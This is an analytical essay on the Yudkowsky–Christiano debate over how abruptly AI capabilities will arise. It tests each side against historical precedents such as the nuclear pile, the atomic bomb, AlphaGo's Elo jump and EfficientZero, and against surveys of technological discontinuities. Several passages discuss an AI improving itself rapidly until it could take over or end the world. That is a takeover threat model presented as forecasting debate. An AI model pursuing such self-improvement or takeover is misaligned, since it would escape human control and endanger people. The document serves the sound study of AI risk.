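By the end of the discussion, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's positions were closer than they had seemed. Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky had argued for a major innovation between dinosaurs and humans, but not for one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model didn't require the later one in the same way. He still expected many changes in brain circuitry after the human and chimpanzee lines separated, but he was less sure of this than of the earlier innovation. Christiano admitted that he might be counting some improvements in circuitry as part of "size" because they usually came with it.

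This raised a problem for Yudkowsky's forecast. Cotra asked the next day why AI's equivalent of the crucial innovation should still be in the future if the innovation itself came long before humans. The equivalent might have been the neural networks of the 1960s, or backpropagation, the standard method of training them, in the 1980s. Progress since then would correspond to the long period in which primate brains grew. Yudkowsky replied in the following log, Christiano and Yudkowsky, that the Wright Flyer hadn't needed a new kind of steel to be the first machine of its kind to fly. His point was that an ability can jump without a jump in the technology. That is consistent, but it means he could no longer derive his forecast from a single new ingredient in the human brain.

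### When would investors have noticed humans?

In the last log, Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed their argument about evolution, this time over whether anyone would have predicted the rise of humans. Yudkowsky argued that a species needs a lot of what general intelligence produces, which he called G, before it beats specialists at anything. A thousand years ago, he noted, humans still couldn't outrun cheetahs. An investor who wanted faster runners would have paid for better muscles and tendons in cheetahs and ignored humans until very late. Similarly, he argued, companies that want profitable robots might ignore AGI until it is nearly ready to take over the world.

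Christiano accepted nearly all of this analogy but thought it left out the important step. Robot companies employ people to design robots, and an AI could take over some of that work long before it was a good robot. Cheetahs had no designers for humans to replace, and natural selection couldn't use human intelligence to improve its methods, whereas an AI company can use a mediocre AI to speed up its research. He therefore wanted to know whether an AI would become useful for design an hour before the world-ending system or two years before it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to replace the designers already sounded like the end of the world to him.

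Christiano accepted that human evolution resembled Yudkowsky's forecast in one respect, in that the winner took almost everything. Yudkowsky compared humanity to a single corporation that had won the race with no competitors. Christiano thought it fairer to say that the competitors were tens of millions of years behind, a normal gap for evolution but a very long one for technology. He expected firms to stay closer together because they can copy each other and because large groups of investors and workers can beat small ones.

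They also disagreed about how predictable the rise of humans was. Yudkowsky said that a forecaster who trusted smooth trends would have dismissed brains five million years ago and again one million years ago. Even 20,000 years ago, the forecaster would have noted that handaxes were unimpressive compared with livers and wasp stings. Christiano thought that things already looked "crazy" by then, since brains had been growing rapidly for millions of years and culture had been speeding up for hundreds of thousands. A forecaster who extended that acceleration would have expected something dramatic within tens of thousands of years. But the forecaster would have had to know to measure brains and culture, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would have.

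### The nuclear pile

One abrupt precedent Yudkowsky cited was the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's group built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The group stacked graphite and uranium until the pile became critical, meaning it could sustain a chain reaction in which neutrons from splitting uranium atoms split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splittings that each one causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Yudkowsky agreed that a nearly critical pile had existed before the critical one, but said it had existed one hour earlier.

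Yudkowsky used the nuclear pile to answer Christiano's claim that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. After *n* generations, one neutron becomes *k*ⁿ neutrons on average. The population therefore shrinks when *k* is 0.999 and grows when *k* is 1.001, even though the two values differ by only 0.2%.

| Generations | *k* = 0.999 | *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
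| 5,000 | 0.0067 | 148 |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | about 22,000 |

For AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible without human help. Yudkowsky's example shows that a small change can turn a process that fades away into one that grows without limit. Christiano's continuous curves don't rule this out, because *k* can rise smoothly through 1.

But growth can be slow even above the threshold. The reaction in Fermi's first run doubled about every two minutes, which was slow enough to control by hand. At *k* = 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. If each generation were a round of AI improvement lasting a month, doubling would take 58 years, and if each lasted an hour, it would take 29 days. A sudden takeoff therefore requires very short rounds or a *k* that quickly rises well above 1.

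The approach to the threshold can also give a warning. If an outside source keeps adding neutrons to a pile with *k* below 1, each added neutron leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, counting itself, which is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Fermi's group measured the rising counts as they added layers and predicted roughly which layer would make the pile critical. Similarly, if human researchers kept contributing improvements and AI multiplied each one tenfold, the effect would be hard to miss before AI could continue alone. The length of the warning would depend on how long *k* took to rise from 0.9 to 1.

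Yudkowsky used human history to estimate that an AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in only a month. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI systems. That is a very short time in evolution, and he thought a month was the equivalent at the pace of technology. Christiano called threshold models of AI "bonkers" and said he would love to bet against them.

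The pile had little immediate effect on the world. It ran at about half a watt on its first day, so it produced little net power, as Yudkowsky had noted of earlier nuclear systems. By early 1945, a reactor at Hanford in Washington state was running at 250 million watts. That growth was extraordinarily fast, but it took more than two years and an enormous construction programme.

### The atomic bomb

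Christiano already counted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his pattern. In the second log, he and colleagues discussed them as what he called "the outer limit of what looks plausible". He was thinking of a project that could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. No earlier weapon came close to the bomb's power. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT, while the largest conventional bomb of the war carried less than five tons of explosive.

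Christiano replied that building the bomb had still required a rich country, several years and tens of billions of today's dollars. He thought it no coincidence that the United States had built it. He first said the country was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons and had put a large fraction of those resources into the bomb. He then corrected himself, putting the American share of world munitions spending at around 35% and the Manhattan Project at only a couple of percent of munitions spending.

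The second figure is about right, though slightly high. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, and the United States produced roughly $180 billion worth of munitions during the war, so the bomb's share was close to 1%. Yudkowsky had named the bomb as an example of a decisive prototype coming from a small part of a large field, and this low share fits that view. But $2 billion was far more than a small team could raise, and few governments could have spent it on a gamble during a war.

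Christiano also separated the power of one bomb from the damage a country could do with its budget. He thought it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more dollars before nuclear weapons significantly improved destruction or deterrence per dollar. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, Shulman agreed that nuclear weapons were an extreme discontinuity, but he dated the big gains in military power per dollar to the hydrogen bomb and the decade after it. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, seven years after Hiroshima.

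Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of answer, asking with some sarcasm whether Christiano would like to "write off the atomic bomb too". He said one could argue that the bomb did little that large numbers of conventional weapons couldn't do. There is some historical support for this. On one night in March 1945, around 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's. Yudkowsky also said that the United States had bluffed Japan into believing it could drop an atomic bomb every week. That overstates the bluff, since American planners in August 1945 expected to have a third bomb ready within days and about three a month after that.

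The atomic bomb was an abrupt jump in technology and in the power of a single weapon, but a much smaller jump in destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky suspected that someone could always find a graph on which the bomb seemed to continue an existing trend. Christiano's measure, destruction per dollar, is relevant because military planners care what they get for their money, but it doesn't capture everything that mattered about being the only country with the bomb.

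Yudkowsky expected AGI to be different from earlier technologies, and he did not base his forecast on the atomic bomb. He said that if AGI were just like coal, nuclear weapons or viral biology, he would be no more worried about it than about them.

### The Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers' aeroplane as an example of something that simply happened one day. The brothers had built earlier prototypes, but those were not machines that "flew but 80% slower". Yudkowsky thought nobody could have predicted the flight by listing earlier vehicles and the industries that used them.

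The Flyer had better precursors than he suggested. In 1896, Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered model flew more than half a mile. The Wrights' 1902 glider carried a pilot for over 600 feet, compared with 120 feet for their first powered flight in December 1903. Before the Flyer, nobody had combined an engine, a pilot and adequate control in one machine that flew, so the final step was still a real jump in ability. But somebody following these experiments would have seen much of the technology already working.

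Christiano's main reply was that the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered. The US Army bought its first Wright aeroplane in 1909, and the first scheduled airline using aeroplanes opened in Florida in 1914. In the log of 22–24 September, Cotra explained that Christiano and Yudkowsky placed AI at different points in this history. Christiano thought AI had already had its first flight, with something like AlexNet, and was now in the long period of improvement that followed. Yudkowsky thought the first flight would be AGI, and that everything so far belonged to the history of travel before aeroplanes.

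Bensinger argued that how crude an invention's first version is depends on the physics of that invention, so a weak first aeroplane is little evidence that the first AGI will be weak. His objection also applies to Yudkowsky's use of the Flyer. The Flyer's first flight lasted 12 seconds, which makes it an odd precedent for an AI that ends the world on its first day, unless AI can improve itself much faster than people improved aeroplanes.

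### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a better case for Yudkowsky because the field was active and had a public contest. In this contest, held every two years, research groups try to predict unpublished protein structures, and the organisers score each prediction out of 100. On the hardest proteins in 2018, the first AlphaFold got a median score of 58.9 and the next-best groups got about 52. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87. Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first version, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

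AlphaFold 2 had a precursor, also from DeepMind, but it was far less useful. Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind had combined many existing ideas in a way nobody else knew how to. Others caught up fairly quickly once they knew what was possible. In July 2021, about eight months after the contest results, David Baker's academic group published a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

Christiano at first said he had "no idea" what AlphaFold was good for and guessed that its value was pretty small. Ten days later, Yudkowsky asked whether it was a surprise, like the transformer, of the kind that Christiano expected to become rarer. Christiano said that it was, and that the gain was probably even larger than the transformer's. His only doubt was about how many people had really worked on the methods AlphaFold beat.

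That was a substantial concession about AlphaFold's ability. The two agreed about its effect more than it seemed, since Yudkowsky also thought that neither version had changed the world much by 2021. Christiano's estimate of its value now looks too low, at least within science. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, and biologists now routinely use predicted structures.

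### Bitcoin

Yudkowsky had asked for an earlier cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and there doesn't seem to have been one. Several of the ideas did exist before Bitcoin, however. The 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin cites Hashcash, a system that makes computers do work before sending a message, and b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash. In 2004, the programmer Hal Finney built a system of reusable digital tokens backed by computing work. None of these became a widely used currency.

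E-gold, an older payment service, handled a lot of money, more than Bitcoin did in its first years, but it depended on a central company, which American prosecutors charged in 2007. Yudkowsky saw e-gold as an example of how regulation creates thresholds, since a 10% better version would still have been illegal. Regulation could plausibly turn a modest difference in design into a large difference in what people can do with a payment service.

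Bitcoin's effects took years to build up. It started running in January 2009, and its first known purchase, two pizzas for 10,000 bitcoins, came 16 months later. The total value of all bitcoins reached $1 billion in 2013 and $1 trillion in 2021. In September 2021, Christiano thought Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of the time. Yudkowsky pointed out that Bitcoin's market value had risen sharply without much effect on housing or steel production, and he expected money flowing into AI to have similarly little effect on them.

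## How far did AlphaGo depart from the trend?

AlphaGo is the precedent that Christiano and Yudkowsky analyzed most carefully with numbers. Yudkowsky had cited it in 2016 as support for his side of the debate with Hanson. In the opening log, he said it contained very little new technology but broke the trend in Go ability. Christiano thought he was overestimating the jump. Go suits this dispute because programs have a long record in the game and can be rated on the same scale as people.

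### Stones and Elo

A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and each step in amateur rank is worth roughly one stone. Amateurs go from around 30 kyu to 1 kyu as they improve, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own nine dan ranks, which are much closer together in strength.

The Elo system instead rates players by their results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) on average, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A 200-point lead therefore means an average score of 76%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. DeepMind treated one stone as equivalent to 230 points, which gives a score of about 79%.

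### Which AlphaGo?

How far AlphaGo departed from the trend depends on which system one measures, and the participants use the names of DeepMind's systems loosely in the logs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first AlphaGo, which combined two kinds of neural network with a search through possible moves. "Policy networks" suggested promising moves, and "value networks" estimated who was winning, so the program did not have to examine every continuation. In October 2015 this version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, though DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

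The first AlphaGo learned partly from human games. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. In December, AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

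Christiano attributed his largest figures to "AlphaZero", but the ratings he used came from the AlphaGo Zero paper. They match a DeepMind (2017) chart that rates an older program, Crazy Stone, at about 1,900 and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) gives AlphaGo Zero's exact rating as 5,185.

### Christiano's calculation

Citing a graph from an old MIRI report on progress in algorithms, Christiano said Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. They had reached 4 or 5 amateur dan in 2012. The first AlphaGo, which beat Fan Hui about four years later, was 4 or 5 stones stronger, and he attributed one of those stones to the extra computing power it used while playing. By this count, it was close to the trend.

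He thought this version was also within one or two stones of the best humans, and that DeepMind could close the gap mostly by adding computing power. So he did not see beating the world's best player as much of a discontinuity.

But Christiano accepted that stopping at AlphaGo understated the jump, because it was a prototype and still improving quickly. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero gained about eight more stones, which put it 12 or 13 stones above the 2012 programs after five years. He called this 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend, subtracted about three to account for computing power, and suggested "6 years ahead of schedule". He then settled on about five years ahead of the nearest competitor, because he suspected DeepMind's way of measuring Elo exaggerated the lead.

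Two and a half hours later, he redid the calculation in Elo. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 level, and he estimated that programs had previously gained about 200 points a year. At that rate the gain would have taken 3,200/200 = 16 years, but it took five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more for inflated ratings, which left 7 to 9 years. In a later edit, he gave 10 years as his best guess and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

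The same method gives very different answers for DeepMind's successive systems. The table uses approximate ratings from DeepMind's chart, except for AlphaGo Zero, whose rating is exact. It does not correct for hardware or inflated ratings.

| System | Year | Elo rating | Gain over 1,900 | Years of progress at 200 a year | Years ahead, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | 2015 | 3,100 | 1,200 | 6 | 3 |
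| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | 2016 | 3,700 | 1,800 | 9 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | 4,800 | 2,900 | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 5,185 | 3,285 | 16.4 | 11.4 |

On these numbers, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was already about five years ahead of the trend. Christiano's claim that AlphaGo was near the trend is roughly true, but only of the version that beat Fan Hui. He came to a similar view, adding that he had understated how much of the gap came from getting up to Lee Sedol's level.

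The units matter too. If the old trend was one stone a year and a stone is 230 points, then 3,200 points is 14 years of progress. That would put AlphaGo Zero 9 years ahead instead of 11. The starting date matters more. Christiano treated 1,900 as the level of 2012, but if the best programs were still at that level in 2015, DeepMind made 16 years of progress in two, and AlphaGo Zero was 14 years ahead.

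The corrections are harder to estimate. AlphaGo Zero used much less hardware during a game than the version that beat Lee Sedol, though training it took an enormous number of practice games. The ratings also came largely from matches between DeepMind's own programs. A program that trains against itself may become especially good at beating similar programs, which would raise its rating more than its strength against other opponents. Yudkowsky had wondered on the first night whether Elo still measured the same thing so far above human level, with so few programs to compare. Christiano agreed that Elo was "extremely problematic" in that range. His figure of 10 years is a reasonable guess from these inputs, but anything from about 7 to 14 would be defensible.

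### Did anyone see it coming?

Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring progress in handicap stones. He asked what the record of computer chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps, and worried that somebody had tried different measures until they found one that made AlphaGo look predictable. He would not have been shocked if even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones, so a gain of eight stones over AlphaGo seemed very strange to him. He also doubted that programs had really been 5 dan in 2012, since they might have earned that rank only under narrow conditions, such as fast games. If they had, it still seemed to him "a HELL of a leap" to go from there to the top professional level in four years.

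Christiano explained that by "stone" he meant a fixed amount of Elo, equal to one stone between ordinary amateurs, and that he was not claiming AlphaGo Zero could give its predecessor an eight-stone handicap. He also pointed out that the Go graph dated from 2014, which answers the charge that somebody invented the trend afterwards. Yudkowsky's other complaint was about whether anyone had used the trend to predict AlphaGo, and the graph's date does not show that anyone did. Yudkowsky did not remember the AI field announcing a year in advance that it was about to beat the professionals. He asked whether Christiano was on record as having predicted it, which he said would be the really impressive feat.

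The philosopher Nick Bostrom had extended the trend in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, writing that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had thought a win over a professional was at least ten years away. Christiano put little weight on remarks like this, saying that DeepMind's marketing could always find an expert with a really bad forecast. But Bostrom used the same rate of progress as Christiano, and the date he forecast was about eight years too late.

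Estimates of how far programs still had to go differed. On Christiano's figures, the best humans were 5 to 7 stones above the programs of 2012, so the trend would have reached them between 2017 and 2019. Elo ratings give a later date. *Truth from zero* puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, so the humans' rating was at most about 3,700. Starting from 1,900 and gaining 200 points a year, programs would have reached that level by about 2021. A forecaster in 2014 who followed the trend could therefore have named almost any year from 2017 to 2024. AlphaGo arrived before all of these dates, but only about a year before the earliest.

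Yudkowsky's surprise followed a different pattern from the ratings. He said that most of the shock came when the first version beat Fan Hui, and relatively little when its successor beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero shocked him less than the original AlphaGo, although he thought it might have been the larger achievement, since it showed "the end of game programming and not just the end of Go". By Christiano's measure, the Fan Hui version was the closest to trend and AlphaGo Zero the furthest from it. But by the time AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017, people had already learned that their old expectations were wrong, so it surprised them less.

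### What the forecasters said about Lee Sedol

Yudkowsky also used AlphaGo as evidence about superforecasters, people whose probability forecasts have proved unusually accurate. He recalled that they had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. He hadn't disagreed at the time, but he became nervous as the match approached and suggested that a friend buy their way out of a bet.

A reader of the logs looked up the forecasts and found much higher numbers. On 8 March 2016, the day before the match, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and its forecast had been fairly stable since early February. Metaculus, another public forecasting site, gave 64%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could take part on both sites, whereas he remembered superforecasters in particular being around 20%. He linked to a comment by one who had given about that figure,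 but admitted that his memory of having read it might be false. On Metaculus, a fair number of people had chosen 20%, but more than 80% of all forecasters there had gone higher.

A forecaster who gave AlphaGo a 20% chance was badly wrong, while one who gave it 65% expected it to win. There is evidence that some people made the 20% forecast, but not that superforecasters as a group did. All these forecasts also came after the news about Fan Hui had made it clear that Go programs were far better than before, so they are a poor guide to how surprising AlphaGo would have been in 2014.

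### Lone programmers and a large laboratory

Christiano attributed the jump in Go to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers. He said Zen, one of the strongest earlier programs, was mostly the work of one person. DeepMind put far more engineering into AlphaGo than anyone had put into an earlier Go program. He would therefore have wanted to plot Elo against spending as well as time, and he thought most reasonable curves would have been roughly right about AlphaGo Zero. He had not drawn one, and he said he didn't know in much detail what had happened in board games.

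AlphaGo can be compared with chess programs, which programmers had competed hard to improve for decades. On 20 September, Christiano asked Yudkowsky to imagine a graph of the strength of chess programs over time and say whether it would show a noticeable jump from neural networks. Yudkowsky guessed that the line would steepen a little for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, then level off, then jump for DeepMind's programs. He did not hold this view strongly, and he couldn't remember anyone saying that the chess trend had broken upwards. He noted that DeepMind had been aiming for simpler, more general code, because chess was already solved well enough to be uninteresting.

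The next day Christiano posted a yearly record of chess ratings from SSDF, the Swedish association that tests chess programs against each other. He thought the last entry included the first use of neural networks to evaluate positions. He wanted to see one more entry before judging the method's effect, so that programmers would have had time to refine it.

AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, gives a rough answer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that existing chess programs were highly tuned to chess and took a lot of human work to adapt to anything else. AlphaZero had no such tuning. It won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, according to *truth from zero*. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Chess programs had been gaining around 50 points a year for decades, so AlphaZero was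 about two years ahead of the trend. This may overstate its lead, since critics objected that Stockfish had to play without its usual library of openings and with a fixed time for each move.

Similar methods from the same laboratory put Go about ten years ahead of trend and chess about two. Christiano's view predicts this difference if chess was the more crowded field. But the difference could also have arisen because the best chess programs often draw with each other, which compresses their ratings, and because older methods of judging a position had always worked much better in chess than in Go.

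The history of chess also partly supported Yudkowsky's view. He said programs had taken much longer in chess than in Go to get from beating good players to beating the champion, and he took this as a sign that such climbs were getting shorter. Christiano answered that going from strong amateur to best human had taken decades in both games. His own figures for Go don't fit that very well. At one stone a year, programs that were 4 or 5 dan in 2012 would have been 1 dan in about 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

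### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up a new result that he thought might settle the matter. A small academic team had just published EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games on a benchmark that allowed only about two hours of play per game. EfficientZero averaged about 190% of a human tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero, and did slightly better than the human on the median game.

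EfficientZero built on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will unfold and then searches through possible actions, much as AlphaGo does. MuZero learns mainly by checking its predictions of things like reward, which gives it little to learn from when it has seen only a few games. EfficientZero also predicts its own internal description of the next screen and compares that with what appears, so it learns from every frame. Two further changes affect how it predicts rewards over several steps and how it reuses old experience.

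Yudkowsky said that the EfficientZero result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. He believed that this line of research was the closest to AGI and that DeepMind had worked hard on it. He said he didn't know how much experience MuZero would have needed to play as well as EfficientZero. Based on the figures he had seen, MuZero trained on 200 million frames and EfficientZero on 100,000, so the improvement would be 2,000-fold at most.

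Much of the argument was about what to compare EfficientZero with. Shah noted that its scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous record. Yudkowsky thought this ratio meant very little and wanted to know how much more experience the earlier program would have needed to match EfficientZero. Christiano agreed that the amount of experience was the right measure. The writer Gwern Branwen then estimated that a version of MuZero designed to reuse old experience would have needed only about four times as much.

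Christiano thought MuZero was the wrong baseline because it had never held the record on this task. The previous record belonged to SPR, a program from a smaller academic group, which already predicted its own internal descriptions but did not search ahead. EfficientZero did both, and he said that merely combining the two older methods would have beaten the record. He guessed that the experience needed had fallen by a factor of four one year, two the next, and then four again with EfficientZero. Four might be too low for the last step, but he didn't find the pattern especially surprising on a benchmark people had worked on for only a few years.

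Christiano said the result would have counted against him if DeepMind had put at least as much effort into the problem after MuZero as the new team did and made little progress. In that case, he would have given a similar project only a 10–20% chance of a big improvement. Barnes asked a friend at DeepMind, who said the company had tried the idea before it was focusing on learning from little data, found that it didn't help, and then ignored it for a while. DeepMind also published a very similar method within days. In one of its tests, adding SPR's kind of prediction to MuZero doubled MuZero's performance, about what Christiano would have guessed.

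On 5 November, Karnofsky asked why the argument had continued after the fourfold estimate. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that a jump of tenfold or more would falsify Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault. He had at first thought the improvement was between 10-fold and 100-fold, and he agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software progress. He still wasn't sure that Gwern's estimate was right.

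Yudkowsky also did not expect the world to end because of a big number on a benchmark. He thought it more likely that some innovation would make a previously impossible step possible with a lot of computing power. In the story he was drafting, the decisive paper looked like only a 20% improvement, but it let another project's AI keep learning as it went along, which had not worked before. Such a jump would barely show on the curves he and Christiano had been comparing.

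On 26 November, Christiano argued that he should gain some credit each time a result turned out to be boring, since an exciting result would have moved people towards Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him, "you win a Bayes point". He blamed the mistake partly on rushing in with exciting news, but admitted that a huge jump here had been possible under his model of AI but not under Christiano's. Christiano replied the next day that the size of the gain was still uncertain and that it was a small update, useful mainly as part of a larger collection.

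### How crowded were these fields?

Ngo thought that EfficientZero might still be a problem for Christiano. He wondered why DeepMind had left an improvement like this to a small team if it believed that games and fast learning were on the path to AGI. Christiano answered that few people at DeepMind or elsewhere cared about learning Atari games in two hours, and that the skill had almost no economic value. He considered this benchmark more neglected than language and vision research had been in the mid-2010s, and that research more neglected than its 2021 equivalent. He expected work on anything close to transformative AI to be much less neglected still, and estimated that the Atari work was at least a thousand times more neglected than such work would be. He would have been really surprised if the paper had turned out to be crucial to making robots work, because large, well-funded teams were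 already trying to do that.

Yudkowsky saw that if this defence makes jumps on unprofitable benchmarks weak evidence against Christiano, it also makes smooth progress on them weak evidence for him. In October, Yudkowsky had posted a graph as slight evidence for Christiano, and most of the records in it came from such benchmarks. Christiano replied only that most things people work on a lot improve gradually. The useful evidence on that claim comes from comparing fields that received different amounts of effort. Chess and Go are such a pair, and they favour Christiano, but even chess received far less money than he expected to go into AI.

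The best support AlphaGo offers Yudkowsky is how quickly Go programs improved once a well-funded laboratory entered a field with few competitors. In the two years after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, DeepMind's programs gained about 2,100 Elo points, which would have taken about ten years at the old rate. Christiano accepted that AI self-improvement would be extremely fast if it followed this pattern, but his argument relied on the field being crowded long before then.

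## Can history show which comparison is the right one?

Christiano attributed the jump in AI's Go performance to how few people had worked on the problem. He had already explained the rise of humans by what evolution selects for, and discounted the atomic bomb because of its cost. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but Yudkowsky objected that Christiano always seemed to have an explanation for such cases.

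### Who has to prove what?

On the first day of Christiano and Yudkowsky's exchange, Yudkowsky called "Takeoff Speeds" "one very long filibuster" for the view that smooth progress is the default. He said the essay dismissed each abrupt case as belonging to the wrong reference class but never argued that competitive manufacturing belonged to the right one, so readers who accepted the dismissals would go back to expecting smooth progress without having seen a reason for it. He wanted Christiano to defend the essay's actual prediction, which he called "asking for a specific miracle". For it to come true, somebody would have to build an AI general enough to double the world economy, and everyone would have to adopt it, four years before anybody built one general enough to end the world.

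Christiano thought the burden of proof was on Yudkowsky. In the next log, when he and colleagues discussed whether the smooth cases were cherry-picked, Christiano said they weren't, because people had looked at all the examples they could find and almost none resembled what Yudkowsky expected of AI. He asked for any example other than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said the Wright Flyer was just as good an example, and that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry and a measure that produce one.

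A week later, Christiano argued that Yudkowsky must be relying on smoothness too. Batteries, solar panels and microscopes improve unsurprisingly in most years, and anybody who expected otherwise would be wrong year after year. So Yudkowsky must have some rule that next year will probably be boring, and he needed to explain why AGI was exempt from it. This is a good argument about ordinary years, but a forecaster who predicts a boring year every time can have an excellent record and still miss the few years that matter.

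Yudkowsky tried to show that gradualism fails outside technology as well. He had heard that Steve Jobs looked for a successor 90% as good as himself and couldn't find one, even with billions of dollars to offer. Yudkowsky asked why the leading AI project should have a close rival if Jobs had none among about eight billion people with nearly the same brain design. He had also spent years writing essays partly in the hope of producing people who could replace him, and thought he had largely failed. Christiano saw no conflict with his own view, since he expected each domain to resemble its own past and people have always varied a lot. The Jobs story is second-hand, and Ngo pointed out that Apple's share price looked very healthy. Even if the story is true, it shows how far ahead of its rivals a leader can be, which is little evidence of how fast the leader improves.

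Yudkowsky made a similar argument using Evergrande. Financial markets, he reasoned, have far more participants than the car or semiconductor industries, let alone AI, and are easier to enter. If prices there still swing late and wildly, wise investors can't be relied on to make AI's impact early and smooth. Prices are a poor comparison, though, because they are supposed to jump. If everyone could see that a share would fall steadily for a month, its owners would sell today and the whole fall would be over by tomorrow. Yudkowsky has a better case that the market was late, since he had read about Evergrande weeks earlier, but judging that would also require counting the troubled companies that people read about and that then recovered.

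### What a survey of past technologies found

Christiano's claim that people had looked at all the examples rested largely on AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The researchers looked for technologies whose progress might have jumped, using their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered a bounty. They collected 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

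For each trend, they calculated the earlier rate of progress and how many years early each new data point arrived. In their example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later it reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They recorded every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They called a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

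The survey found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Ten events account for those 14.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
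| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
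| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the largest case, as Christiano had said. Of the others, the telegraph and the missile mattered a great deal, but some mattered little. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years until its owners sold it to lay cables, and the Paris Gun could rarely hit a target smaller than a city.

The number of years can also be large because a measure had been stagnant. This method puts the Eiffel Tower around 10,000 years ahead of its time, because nobody had built anything much taller than the pyramids for more than four thousand years. The researchers did not count this jump as robust.

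Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats that figure as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends they suspected of having them. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumed that a third of these would prove large and robust under closer study, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

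The chance in any given year is much lower. The average trend in the AI Impacts survey had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, or roughly 1% per decade. Yet Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the results had made her think such jumps were more common than she had previously believed. The jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend. A forecaster who always predicts no jump will therefore usually be right, but will miss a fair amount of the progress.

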